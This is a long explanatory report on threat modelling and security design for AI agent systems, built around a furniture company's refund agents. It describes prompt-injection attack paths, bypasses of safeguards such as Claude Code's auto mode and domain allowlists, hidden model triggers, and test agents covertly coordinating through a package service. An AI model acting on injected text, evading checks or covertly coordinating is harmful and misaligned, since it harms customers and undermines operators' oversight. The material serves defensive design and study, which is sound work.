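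In the refund calculation, if the true value of each of the ticket route's three chances could be anywhere from half to double the invented value, the chance of success per try could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 24%. That range is too wide for predicting losses. But even at the low end, 100 independent tries would have about a 31% chance of at least one success, so the analyst can still conclude that the route needs a stronger control. It's worth checking whether a decision depends on the guesses before spending time improving them.

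Impact is usually easier to estimate than likelihood. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) first assesses how severe harm to each asset would be, then uses attack trees to estimate how likely that harm is. The paper applies this method to a personal agent that runs on OpenClaw, and measures how much network restrictions and narrower permissions reduce the risk by limiting what a successful prompt injection can do. The furniture company knows what its tables cost, so it can do the first step without knowing anything about attackers.

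The analyst can then rank the threats using facts that can be checked: how bad the worst result would be, whether anyone could undo it, who could start the attack, and whether any check that doesn't depend on a model could stop it. Before the company adds the payment check, a refund of an arbitrary amount should come first, because anyone can send an email and nothing limits the loss. Once the check is in place, the leak of private order details through the refund agent's mail tool becomes more urgent, because anyone can attempt that too and the company can't take the data back. The false approval ranks lower because each success costs at most one order.

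Some harms are serious enough to deal with even if they seem unlikely. Doshi and colleagues include leaks of customer data and medical records among these, and prefer rules that make a leak impossible to safeguards that make it rarer. A hidden trigger in the language model is harder to judge. Few people could plant one, and the furniture company has little chance of finding it, but the payment check would limit the damage even if the trigger went undetected.

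Mistakes are different because the company can often count them. It could run the refund agent on the records of 1,000 past deliveries, without letting it issue refunds, and count how often it misreads a courier's note about a neighbour. That gives a usable estimate because couriers don't reword their notes to defeat the agent.

When two threats seem equally serious, the analyst can start with the one whose fix covers more paths. Two of the refund system's five paths end at the payment interface and three end at outgoing mail. Restricting the mail service to the address on the customer's order would stop all three mail paths from delivering private data to an address an attacker had put in an email. Schneider recommends at least two independent controls for every high-priority step. Two filters that use the same model shouldn't count as independent, because wording that gets past one may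 well get past the other.

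## How well threat modelling finds real problems

Microsoft has used STRIDE since 1999 but has never published figures on how well it works. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, was the first attempt to measure this, and it found that people using STRIDE missed more threats than they identified. The study covered 57 master's students over three years of a software course. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a newspaper publisher's online system that had no security controls yet. Two experts decided which threats in Microsoft's catalogue applied to the system and marked each team's report.

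On average, a team found 21 correct threats, listed 5 wrong ones and missed 39. About 81% of what a team reported was correct, but it found only 36% of the threats that applied. Each correct threat took about 33 minutes of one person's time, or roughly twice that including the write-up.

The best team found 53 of 55 threats, while the worst found 8 of 60. Excluding the best team lowers the average share found from 36% to 29%. Teams that spent longer didn't find more correct threats. The students rated the method as fairly easy, but the researchers thought the students had little idea how much they had missed.

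In the third year, 16 students in four teams added login and access controls to the system before analysing it. Their diagrams were more than three times as large, and they found 31% of the threats, one every two hours. Four teams are too few to explain the slower pace, but the share of missed threats was about as high as before.

### Single parts, pairs and whole scenarios

Those students checked one element of the diagram at a time. Another version of STRIDE checks pairs of interacting parts, which might work better because parts that are secure separately can be insecure together. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018) tested both versions in a controlled experiment. According to *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), neither did significantly better on correctness, speed or the share of threats found. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE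 variants* (2022) describes the original result for the share found differently. The replication, with 45 students, again found no significant difference in correctness or speed. It didn't count missed threats, so it can't settle the disagreement.

These experiments provide little evidence about attack paths, because a pair of parts is only a short piece of most paths. The false approval in the refund system, for example, crosses four connections.

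*Finding security threats that matter*, a later study by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues with the same main title, came closer to testing whole paths. According to Tuma's preprint, the participants were 15 engineers from two automotive companies. Each company had one team using ordinary STRIDE and another using a variant called eSTRIDE. The eSTRIDE teams first worked out which assets mattered, then followed scenarios through the diagram. Both methods produced the same number of threats in the time available, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones.

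This result supports starting from the effects that matter, as the refund system's analyst did. But there were only four teams, so the result could depend a lot on who was on them. It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from following scenarios and how much from identifying assets first.

### Four months at New York City Cyber Command

Finding threats is useful only if someone acts on them. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues studied this in 2017 at the agency that defends New York City's government from cyber attacks. They taught 25 of its 67 staff Center of Gravity, a method from military planning. Each person identifies the asset their work most depends on, then works out what could disable it and how to protect it.

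The two-hour training consisted of a class and an individual session in which participants applied the method to their own jobs. Participants took 37 minutes on average to complete an analysis and a defence plan. Together they proposed 147 measures. By their own assessment, 33% were new, 31% would improve existing defences and the rest were already in place. Two of the agency's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would probably address the threats, although only 16 had enough detail to carry out immediately.

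The researchers checked the agency's logs 120 days later. Staff had introduced multi-factor login for 80 accounts, which had stopped attackers from taking over five privileged ones. They had also put monitoring sensors on 1,331 computers that previously had none, and used them to detect and respond to 541 intrusion attempts. Outside security researchers had found three previously unknown vulnerabilities in a public web server during a 24-hour bug bounty run by the agency.

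These are real benefits, but the study had no comparison group. Multi-factor login is standard advice, and new sensors on unmonitored computers would probably detect something whatever the reason for installing them. Stevens and colleagues reply that the agency already followed the usual security standards and still hadn't taken these steps. That is a good reason to think the exercise helped, though another kind of review might have led to the same changes. The staff also volunteered, so the most enthusiastic may have been more likely to take part.

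The agency was improving the defences of systems it already ran, so the study doesn't show how much threat modelling improves a new design. One of the two participants who didn't find the method useful had trouble applying it to cloud services. He compared his own systems to a castle and complained that "there's this other castle somewhere out there, we don't know where". The payments team has the same problem with its courier.

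### AI models that write threat models

AI models can produce a threat model in minutes, and researchers have tested several ways of using them. Results are easiest to interpret when the model only has to classify a case that someone has already described. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) compared AI models with seven human experts on preliminary security risk analysis. A general-purpose model got 47% of the cases right in under a minute, and the experts did better. A model with extra training for the task beat six of the seven experts.

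Results on other classification tasks were less encouraging. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested 52 configurations of eight models on sorting threats to 5G phone networks into STRIDE's categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to make them reliable. In a similar exercise, *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) found that models missed second-order threats, which follow from an earlier threat and make up most of an attack path.

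Threat models written from scratch are harder to grade. *Auspex* (2025) had eight experts review threat scenarios that its AI tool had written for their systems, and six found them realistic. The main exception involved a whole platform rather than a single application, so it was the case most like an agent system that spans several services. A list of threats can also be realistic and still omit most of the important ones.

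Language models also invent parts of attack graphs. *GARAGE* (2026) had models draw 320 attack graphs for vehicles and compared them with graphs that experts had reconstructed. About 77% of the models' graphs contained at least one invented element. The rate ranged from 52.5% for GPT 5.2 to 95% for Qwen3-Coder. Newer models may do better, but an invented connection is a serious error because every attack path that uses it is also invented.

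Some researchers also use AI models to score the results. *ThreatForest* (2026) used a panel of models to score attack trees that other models had written. It acknowledges that the scoring and writing models can share blind spots, and it didn't measure how often its tool invented threats.

The most relevant study for threats across services concerns Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets an AI shopping agent pay on a user's behalf. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) used MAESTRO to catalogue 48 threats to the protocol. To test how many of these an AI tool called STRIDE-GPT would find, they ran it with GPT-5.3 once for each of five ways to deploy the protocol. Its 124 entries covered 32 of the 48 threats, 19 fully and 13 partly. Two outside annotators concluded that the 16 missed threats were valid and distinct from those the tool had found.

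| Kind of threat | In the catalogue | Found fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| Getting an agent to authorise something the user didn't intend | 10 | 6 |
| Making an action appear to have someone else's authority | 9 | 8 |
| Getting an agent to trust malicious software, tools or directories | 13 | 9 |
| Reusing or altering the state of a transaction | 9 | 6 |
| Hiding who was responsible | 7 | 3 |

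The catalogue includes threats that cross services. In one, a shop's competitor runs a tool with nearly the same name as the real tool for price quotes. Some shopping agents call it by mistake and reveal details of live transactions. The competitor then uses those details to call tools reserved for the service that issues payment credentials. The attack needs both steps. The table's totals don't separate such threats from the rest, so the study can't show whether STRIDE-GPT was worse at finding them.

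### Agent frameworks against plain STRIDE

Aviv and colleagues counted 48 threats for MAESTRO and 32 for STRIDE, but this is weak evidence that MAESTRO is better, because they scored both against a catalogue they had built with MAESTRO. They also put much more work into the MAESTRO analysis than into the STRIDE one, which consisted of five automatic runs of STRIDE-GPT. STRIDE-GPT found no threats missing from the catalogue, which is better evidence for MAESTRO, although the researchers used an AI model to do most of the matching.

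Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment comparing people who use an agent-specific framework with people who use plain STRIDE on the same agent system. Claims that the newer frameworks work better rest mainly on argument and case studies. For example, *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) applies MAESTRO to an agent that monitors a network. It argues that analysts can't use STRIDE to trace threats through an agent's memory, planning and tools, but it doesn't test this by having people analyse the agent with STRIDE.

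The AI-specific method missed prompt injection, and Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also found gaps shared by all three methods they tried. Nine of the ten categories in OWASP's older list for language models were relevant to the company's email system, but all three methods found no threats in five of those nine. The five included supply chains, agents with too much freedom to act, and unsafe handling of a model's output. Those three risks would all matter in the refund system. The researchers studied only one system, and looked only at its AI components and the data flowing in and out of them.

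*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's work on agents scored highest, at 65.3%. This is weak evidence, because an AI model generated the original list of about 1,700 candidate threats and a single certified professional did the first review. The scores also seem to run from 1 to 3 for each threat. If so, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. A framework can also mention a threat without helping an analyst find it in a real system.

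Even the highest-scoring frameworks miss some threats. In August 2025, *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* listed "emergent covert coordination" among the threats that OWASP's guide didn't cover. Nine months later, OpenAI's test agents left notes for each other in a package service.

### Counting threats that nobody noticed

Calculating the share of threats a team missed requires a complete list of the real ones, which doesn't exist for any realistic system. Scandariato and colleagues used Microsoft's catalogue instead. A team got credit only for threats that matched an entry, so a real threat outside the catalogue counted as an error. A student who thought of something like the refund system's neighbour mistake could have scored lower for it.

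The result also depends on what counts as one threat. The researchers let teams give a single example of each kind of threat, which left about 60 to find. If they had counted each kind separately for every part of the diagram it applied to, the average total would have been 214, and 21 correct threats would have been 10% of it.

Two teams can estimate the total number of threats without a full list by working separately and comparing their results. Suppose one team finds 20 threats, the other finds 15, and 10 appear in both sets. The second team found half of the first team's threats, so it may have found about half of all threats, and the total would be about 30. Together the teams found 25, leaving about five undiscovered. This method assumes that every threat is equally easy to find. If both teams trust the tickets, both will miss the false approval, and the estimate will be too low.

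Researchers can also test threat modelling on software with known flaws. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) compares an AI-assisted tool, ThreMoLIA, with Microsoft's tool on two deliberately vulnerable applications. This avoids relying on an expert's opinion of the right answers. But finding a flaw that nobody knew about doesn't count in a tool's favour, and if the applications are public, the AI model may have learned their flaws in training.

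Flaws from real products have a different bias. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026), a study of code review, used flaws found by bug bounties, hired testers and the company's engineers, and notes that each source tends to find some kinds of flaw more than others.

Most of the experiments with people used students, who may not work as practitioners do. Scandariato's students had three lectures of two and a half hours each, while most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly had at most two hours of training in threat modelling. But practitioners know their own systems, so an engineer at the furniture company would know how couriers really fill in delivery notes. Tuma and colleagues found that security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results, which is some reason to take the student studies seriously.

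Prevention is harder still to measure. If the payments team decides at the design stage not to give the refund agent a mail tool, no log will record the data thefts this prevents. New York's agency had something to count only because it added controls to systems that attackers were already targeting.

### Long lists and little change

One objection to threat modelling is that it produces long lists that few people act on. Scandariato and colleagues estimate that one analyst working at the students' speed would need up to 26 working days to go through every possible threat on the largest of the first ten diagrams. *TRACE* (2026) lists the large number of threats as a well-known weakness of STRIDE, along with its dependence on a good diagram and its lack of any ranking. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) cites a study of five projects at one company that identified 21 obstacles to adopting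 threat modelling. In *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) note that few studies have examined how organisations use threat modelling.

The complaint about the length of the lists is easier to answer, because the students grouped similar threats and reported about 26 per team, which is manageable. Ranking can also be fairly consistent. Aviv and colleagues had eight people score threats to the payment protocol using the same rules, and their scores matched the original severity level in 111 of 120 cases. A team's priorities therefore needn't depend on who does the scoring, although agreement doesn't prove that the levels are right.

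There is less evidence about how threat modelling affects design. Scandariato and colleagues had the third-year students write security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, every team assumed the system had some way to check who its users were. Afterwards, the teams asked for passwords that were hard to guess, sessions that expired and monitoring of suspicious logins. The researchers call these observations preliminary because there were only four teams and the students had more time to think about the system before writing the second set. Some of the new requirements were also too detailed for that stage of the project.

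A method that misses most threats can still be worthwhile if the team would have missed even more without it. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked seven people at the company what they thought of the three methods' results. One was struck by the risk of data leaking through cloud services and said, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own."

Missed threats are also a reason to have more than one group review the system. If two teams each found 36% of the threats and their misses were independent, they would find about 59% between them. In practice the combined figure would probably be lower because their findings would overlap more, especially if both teams worked from the same diagram. An AI tool could provide an inexpensive extra review, as long as someone checks its findings against the real system. It would also need more input than the team's own diagram, or it might repeat the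 team's assumptions.

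## Security decisions that belong at the design stage

Threat modelling can prevent attacks that nobody on the team thought of if it leads to a change in the system's structure. For example, if a refund agent never receives a customer's own words, the team doesn't have to predict every sentence a dishonest customer might write. Such a change is easy to make at the design stage, but once several teams have built on the original design, it affects all of them.

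### Choices that other services come to depend on

Five choices become especially hard to change.

| Choice | Changing it on paper | Changing it after launch |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents there are | Draw two boxes instead of one | Divide one agent's tools, tokens, notes and logs between two |
| Which agent reads strangers' text | Move an arrow | Rewrite every agent that has come to rely on the customer's wording |
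| Whose credentials each agent uses | Change a label | Get every service that accepts the old token to accept a narrower one |
| What an agent remembers | Cross out a store | Work out which saved notes came from strangers and who now relies on them |
| Where data can leave | Remove an arrow | Find another way to do the work that uses the route |

The wording of a prompt, the choice of filter and the size of a refund limit can usually be decided after the design stage, because one team can change each of them in one place.

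Huang (2026), in *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework*, would instead begin by asking what the agent may do without a person. He treats reversibility as the most important consideration. The triage agent could safely draft replies, because an employee can delete a bad draft, but the company may never recover a refund. Huang argues that a team that skips this question can't later tie the agent's permissions to particular tasks without rewriting the software that coordinates its work. He is a consultant arguing from experience and gives no measurements.

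### No session with all three ingredients

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that people who combine tools themselves can stay safe only by never giving an agent private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out at the same time. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens this into a design rule that allows an agent at most two of three abilities in any one session: processing untrustworthy input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing something or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent.

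The refund agent has all three. It needs order records, so the company would have to remove text written by strangers or have a person approve each payment and email. Splitting the work between two agents isn't enough, because if the triage agent copies a customer's words into a ticket, those words enter the refund agent's session too.

Of the three conditions for data theft, the outbound route is usually the easiest to remove, according to Willison's blog collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. He praises ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which limits outbound requests with fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. In this mode, malicious text can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong but has fewer ways to send data out.

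A list of permitted destinations can fail if an attacker can use one of them. In a case Willison describes, Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only approved domains, including Anthropic's own. Researchers showed that an attacker could have files uploaded there to the attacker's own account. Salesforce's list included a domain whose registration had lapsed, and researchers registered it.

The Rule of Two also has a gap. In *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025), Willison objects that an agent without access to private data can still do harm if it reads strangers' text and can change things, as when an agent reads emails and cancels deliveries. Meta also says that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, so a refund agent could follow it and still make the neighbour mistake.

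### What human approval catches

Human approval is the usual way to make an exception to the Rule of Two, but people often approve things without checking them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who used its coding agent. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

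The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its classifier. Still, the decline over a session suggests that agents should be designed to ask for approval rarely. It may also help if they ask about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to run individual commands. Part of that gap may be because plans need changing more often.

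The furniture company could approve small refunds automatically and have a person review larger ones, with the order and delivery record on screen. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, never the agent.

### Fixed fields instead of free text

The triage agent could fill in three fields instead of writing a summary: an order number, a complaint type from a list of six, and the number of missing items. The ticket store could reject anything else. A customer then couldn't get "refund approved by support" into a ticket, because no field would accept it.

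This works only if ordinary software enforces the format. It also loses information. A customer might explain that the table arrived but the courier left it in the rain, which may not match any complaint type, so a person would have to handle the case. A customer can also still lie by choosing "never arrived" for a table that was delivered.

*The LLMbda Calculus* describes the dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text directly. A second model reads that text and can only return values, such as a date or an amount. CaMeL, a defence based on this pattern, has the planning model write a short program before any untrusted text arrives. Malicious text can then change the values in the program but usually can't add a step to it.

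Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, a standard test in which agents do office tasks while reading malicious text. With its policy checks switched off, CaMeL relied on the separation alone and resisted 617 of the 622 attacks in the runs that finished. In about two thirds of the test's combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool that the plan would never use.

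In two of the five successful attacks, the task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The planning model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file asked for, which defeated the purpose of the separation. Tasks like this are common. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most defences can't support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads, such as following a configuration file.

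### Narrow, short-lived credentials

If an agent holds one powerful token for months, an attacker who steals it has a long time to misuse it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity and replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done. They also recommend checking permissions at every request, because an approval granted at start-up may be out of date.

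Token exchange is a standard way to limit an agent's access to what a task needs. For example, a refund agent proves its identity to an authorisation server and asks to refund order 4417. The server checks whether the agent is allowed to do this and returns a token that permits one refund of up to €400 on that order within the next five minutes. The agent gives this token to the payment interface, which rejects it for any other order. Someone who steals the token can use it only for that refund, and only until it expires.

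Huang prefers this to letting an agent use a person's own token, which would let the agent do everything that person can. The Model Context Protocol has a related rule against token passthrough. A server must reject tokens that weren't issued for it, and it must not pass a client's token on to another service. Otherwise, the second service could mistake the server's request for the client's and log the wrong caller.

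Authority should also shrink when one agent delegates work to another. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the receiving agent can use only the tools allowed to both agents, has a smaller budget, and inherits any approval requirements already in force. In the paper's own evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8% of policy violations, and the agents completed 86.9% of their tasks.

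The main drawback is that every service has to understand the narrower tokens, so the decision to use them belongs in the design. A failure of the authorisation server can also stop all refunds. Narrow tokens don't prevent the false approval, because the dishonest customer wants a refund on their own order, which the token allows.

Huang would also have each token record the purpose of the task, so that an agent helping one customer couldn't read the whole customer database. But a model infers that purpose from the user's request, so a wrong inference could still give the agent too much access.

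### Checks outside the model

The payment interface rejects any payment above the order price. This check runs outside the model, so it works the same way however persuasive an email is. Another advantage, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, is that tightening a rule can't permit anything the old rule blocked, as long as the checks work correctly. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee that it will keep blocking everything it blocked before.

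Someone still has to write the rules, and those rules can be wrong or incomplete. Huang warns about rules that name a particular tool instead of an effect. For example, an agent forbidden to send external email might still trigger one through another tool. A rule in the mail service that allows messages only to the address on the order would cover both routes. Microsoft lists the general drawbacks of such controls as more complex software, slower responses, and extra work on logs and approvals.

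### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow labels, like those in ChainCaps, can catch leaks that a single permission check would miss. They can also mark data as untrusted, so that a check can keep it away from sensitive tools. But because a language model mixes everything in its prompt, the labels spread to harmless data, a problem researchers call label creep. After the refund agent reads one private record, the system has to treat everything the agent writes as private, including a harmless question to the courier.

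In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, without using real models, to study how the arrangement of agents affects the share of calls that introduce or inherit a sensitive label. Dividing the work among more agents reduced this share because each agent's separate prompt limited the spread of labels. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also reduced it. Letting agents message each other directly helped too, because a coordinator picks up the labels of the messages it relays.

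But more links mean more places to monitor. Five agents that can all contact each other have 10 links, while 20 have 190. No arrangement eliminated label creep, so a company also needs a safe way to remove labels, such as having a person approve the release of a particular document.

Labels can greatly reduce how much work an agent finishes. The table combines Garby and colleagues' tests of CaMeL with three other results. They cite one of these from the developers of TypeGuard, a similar system. *ToolFence* (2026) timed CaMeL against an undefended agent, and *SPIDES* (2026) estimated the overhead of its own label system for agents that browse the web.

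| What was compared | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Banking tasks completed by CaMeL with GPT-5.2, policy checks off and on | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| The same with MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Workplace chat tasks completed under TypeGuard, policies off and on | 15 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Average time per AgentDojo run, undefended and with CaMeL | 6.3 seconds | 81.7 seconds |
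| Cost per browsing task, undefended and with *SPIDES* | $0.17–$0.66 | $0.37–$1.42 |

With its policy checks on, CaMeL stopped every attack in the runs that finished. But separation alone stopped more than 99% of them, so the checks blocked only the last few and cut the number of completed tasks almost in half. The checks may help more in practice than these results suggest, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and a real attacker would adapt to the defence.

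The exact figures are uncertain. Each banking result comes from only 16 different tasks, each run three times. The papers that measured CaMeL also promote competing systems. One of them, *AgentSys* (2026), found that CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30% of ordinary tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model. Some of the lost tasks were also ones that no secure policy would allow, as TypeGuard's developers point out about their own results.

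Careful exceptions can recover much of the loss. Garby and colleagues built an agent that can mark an untrusted value as acceptable for a particular purpose. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL running without policy checks, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent can't use labels to tell a genuine bill from a false one if the user has told it to trust the file.

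Labels are also easy to implement wrongly. Suppose a program sets a public flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so the flag keeps its public label even though it reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues found a leak of this kind in CaMeL and gave a computer-checked proof that their own system doesn't have it.

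### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a system's security must never depend on the model behaving well, and all these controls fit that position. Operating systems treat programs in much the same way, checking the operations a program requests without first deciding whether the program is trustworthy.

The most obvious objection to labels and separate agents is that they may look excessive now that models have become good at resisting attacks. Anthropic hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode, which uses the classifier. When the models ran without that protection, the average success rate was still only 0.09%.

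This is good evidence that attacks have become harder, but 72 scenarios are a small sample. Even if they were a random sample of all possible attacks, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 4% by the rule of three. The attackers had also tuned their texts against an older model, so the test doesn't show how well attacks adapted to the current one would work. Within weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode in 60–80% of a small set of attempts, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. By his account, Anthropic replied that auto mode was not a security guarantee.

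Earlier defences also looked strong until attackers adapted. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes a study in which researchers at organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of these defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but the researchers broke most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. People in a competition with a $20,000 prize fund defeated all 12.

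Another objection is that nobody can write the rules. A program can't enforce "Don't share sensitive information" without knowing which information is sensitive and who may see it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that turning ordinary instructions into correct, enforceable rules is an unsolved problem. If a model translates the instructions, the system depends on a model again.

How much an agent system has to rely on its model for security depends on the task. The rule "refund no more than the order price" is short, precise and easy to enforce, so a refund system has no good reason to rely on the model to follow it. A research assistant that has to follow setup guides from the web is much harder to cover with rules, and a more robust model may be its best protection against many harms. Its designers can still limit the damage by denying it access to private data and payment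 tools.

### Whether early fixes are cheaper

People often justify early review by saying that a flaw costs 100 times as much to fix after release as during design. One source is Barry Boehm, a software engineer who published charts in 1976 and 1981 based largely on big projects at companies such as IBM, GTE and TRW. The multiple was always much lower for small projects, and in 2001 Boehm and Victor Basili put it at about 5 for small, non-critical systems. They also said that good architecture can greatly reduce the multiple even for large systems, by confining each fix to a small part of the software.

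Another popular set of multiples for the cost of fixing a defect runs from 1 in design to 6.5 in coding, 15 in testing and up to 100 after release. Presenters usually credit the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", which was an internal IBM training programme. Laurent Bossavit, who investigates software folklore, traced the numbers to a 1987 textbook by Roger Pressman, which cited course notes from 1981. Nobody seems to have found a study behind them.

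Newer evidence contradicts the general claim. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that fixing a problem in a later phase did not consistently or substantially take more effort than fixing it soon after it appeared. The teams used an unusually disciplined development process, so less careful teams might get different results. The study measured developers' effort, not the harm a flaw could cause before it was fixed.

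These findings are a good reason to stop quoting the 100-fold figure, but they are less informative about the five structural choices. If the payment interface fails to reject a negative amount, one developer can correct it in an afternoon, perhaps as easily in year two as in week two. If six programs share a token that can write to any address, replacing it involves all six, and one forgotten program can stop the company from revoking the old token. A choice is harder to change when more parties depend on it, and time matters mainly because that number tends to grow.

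Nobody appears to have measured this for agent systems, so it remains an untested argument. It is consistent with Boehm and Basili's point about architecture and with what happened at OpenAI. The company patched individual flaws in its package service within two days but removed the service from the test environment only after the attack on Hugging Face.

### The case against heavy early review

A long review of the first design can waste time, because a team may replace the model, merge two agents or abandon the idea a month later. A prototype can show in a day what nobody can know beforehand, such as how customers will word their complaints and how often the courier's notes will be ambiguous. It can also expose false assumptions that a review would repeat, such as the belief that a test machine has no internet access.

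A long list of requirements also encourages teams to avoid the review, or to build first and present the result as finished. These are strong arguments against settling everything in advance, but weaker ones against settling the few choices that will be hard to reverse.

A sensible compromise is to let the team build prototypes freely with invented customers, a fake payment service and no way to send data out. The review then happens before the agent gets its first real credential or another team starts to rely on it. By then the team has learned what it needs, but the structure is still easy to change. The main danger is that the prototype goes into production without a review, so its temporary credentials should expire on a fixed date.

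### A review that several teams can run

For the refund system, the review could be one meeting of six people, each with something specific to bring.

| Who attends | What they bring |
|---|---|
| An engineer from support | Everyone who can put text into a ticket, and what the mail tokens allow |
| An engineer from payments | What the refund token allows, and which limits the payment interface enforces itself |
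| The employee who manages the courier contract | The courier's answers about who writes its free text and where it sends the company's questions |
| Someone who handles complaints every day | Real examples of confusing delivery notes |
| A security specialist | The joint map and the attack paths on it |
| The manager responsible for losses | The authority to change the plan or accept a risk |

The teams should draw the map beforehand, so that the meeting can go straight to the connections with a different owner at each end. For each connection, the sending team explains what outsiders can influence, and the receiving team explains what that could cause. The group then decides on the five structural choices. The person who handles complaints attends because they read delivery notes all day and would readily spot the neighbour mistake, which everyone else could easily miss.

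The written output can fit on two pages. It should contain the map, each decision with its reason, each assumption with its owner, and each security invariant with the software that enforces it and a test that would detect a violation. A security invariant is a statement that must always hold, such as "The refund agent can email only the address on the order."

Only a few findings should block progress:

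- A stranger's text can lead to an irreversible action, and nothing outside the model limits it.
- An agent needs a credential that nobody can narrow or revoke.
- A connection has no owner on one side.
- The design depends on an assumption that someone could test but hasn't.

Findings that aren't on the short list of blocking issues can go on an ordinary task list with a date. The manager may overrule a block but has to sign a written statement of what could be lost. Without the short list, a security specialist has to argue every finding from scratch, and the team can't tell which objections are serious.

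### What official guidance and law require

The most detailed official advice for agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published in May 2026. It tells developers to deal with threats in the design, before development and deployment. It recommends separate identities, short-lived credentials, and dividing functions between agents, with strict controls on what passes from one to another. It also says that agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs that record their actions.

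The agencies' broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. The refund agent handles customers' addresses and money, so a company that followed this strictly would have a person issue the refunds. The guidance isn't law, and the agencies give no figures on how much each measure helps.

In the United States, NIST's secure development framework recommends threat modelling or a similar method during design, and a review of the design by automated tools or by qualified people who didn't work on it. The framework is voluntary, although a customer can require it in a contract. The European standards body ETSI has a standard for AI systems, EN 304 223, that includes threat modelling among its baseline requirements. It is also voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

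European Union law does impose duties, but they depend on what the system does.

| Law | Who it covers | What it requires at the design stage |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | Organisations that decide how to use people's personal data | Build in data protection when choosing how to process the data, and by default use only what each purpose needs |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Assess security risks and use the results in planning and design, and take care when including other companies' components |
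| AI Act | Mainly providers of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk | Manage risks throughout the system's life, and make the system resilient to outsiders who try to change its behaviour |

If the furniture company has customers in the EU, the EU's data protection law already applies to its refund system. That gives the company a legal reason, as well as a security one, to ask whether the refund agent needs the whole email or only an order number. The Cyber Resilience Act probably wouldn't apply to agents the company builds for its own use, but it could apply to a supplier that sells agent software to the company. Most of the Act's duties begin in December 2027.

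Handling refunds is unlikely to count as high-risk under the AI Act, but deciding who gets a loan generally does. For high-risk systems, the Act generally requires a written agreement between the provider and the companies that supply its tools and components, covering the information and technical access the provider will get. Providers should check when these duties start, because the European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone the original date of August 2026.

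## Keeping the threat model current after launch

A threat model that is correct when the furniture company launches its refund system can be wrong six months later, even if nobody edits either agent's code.

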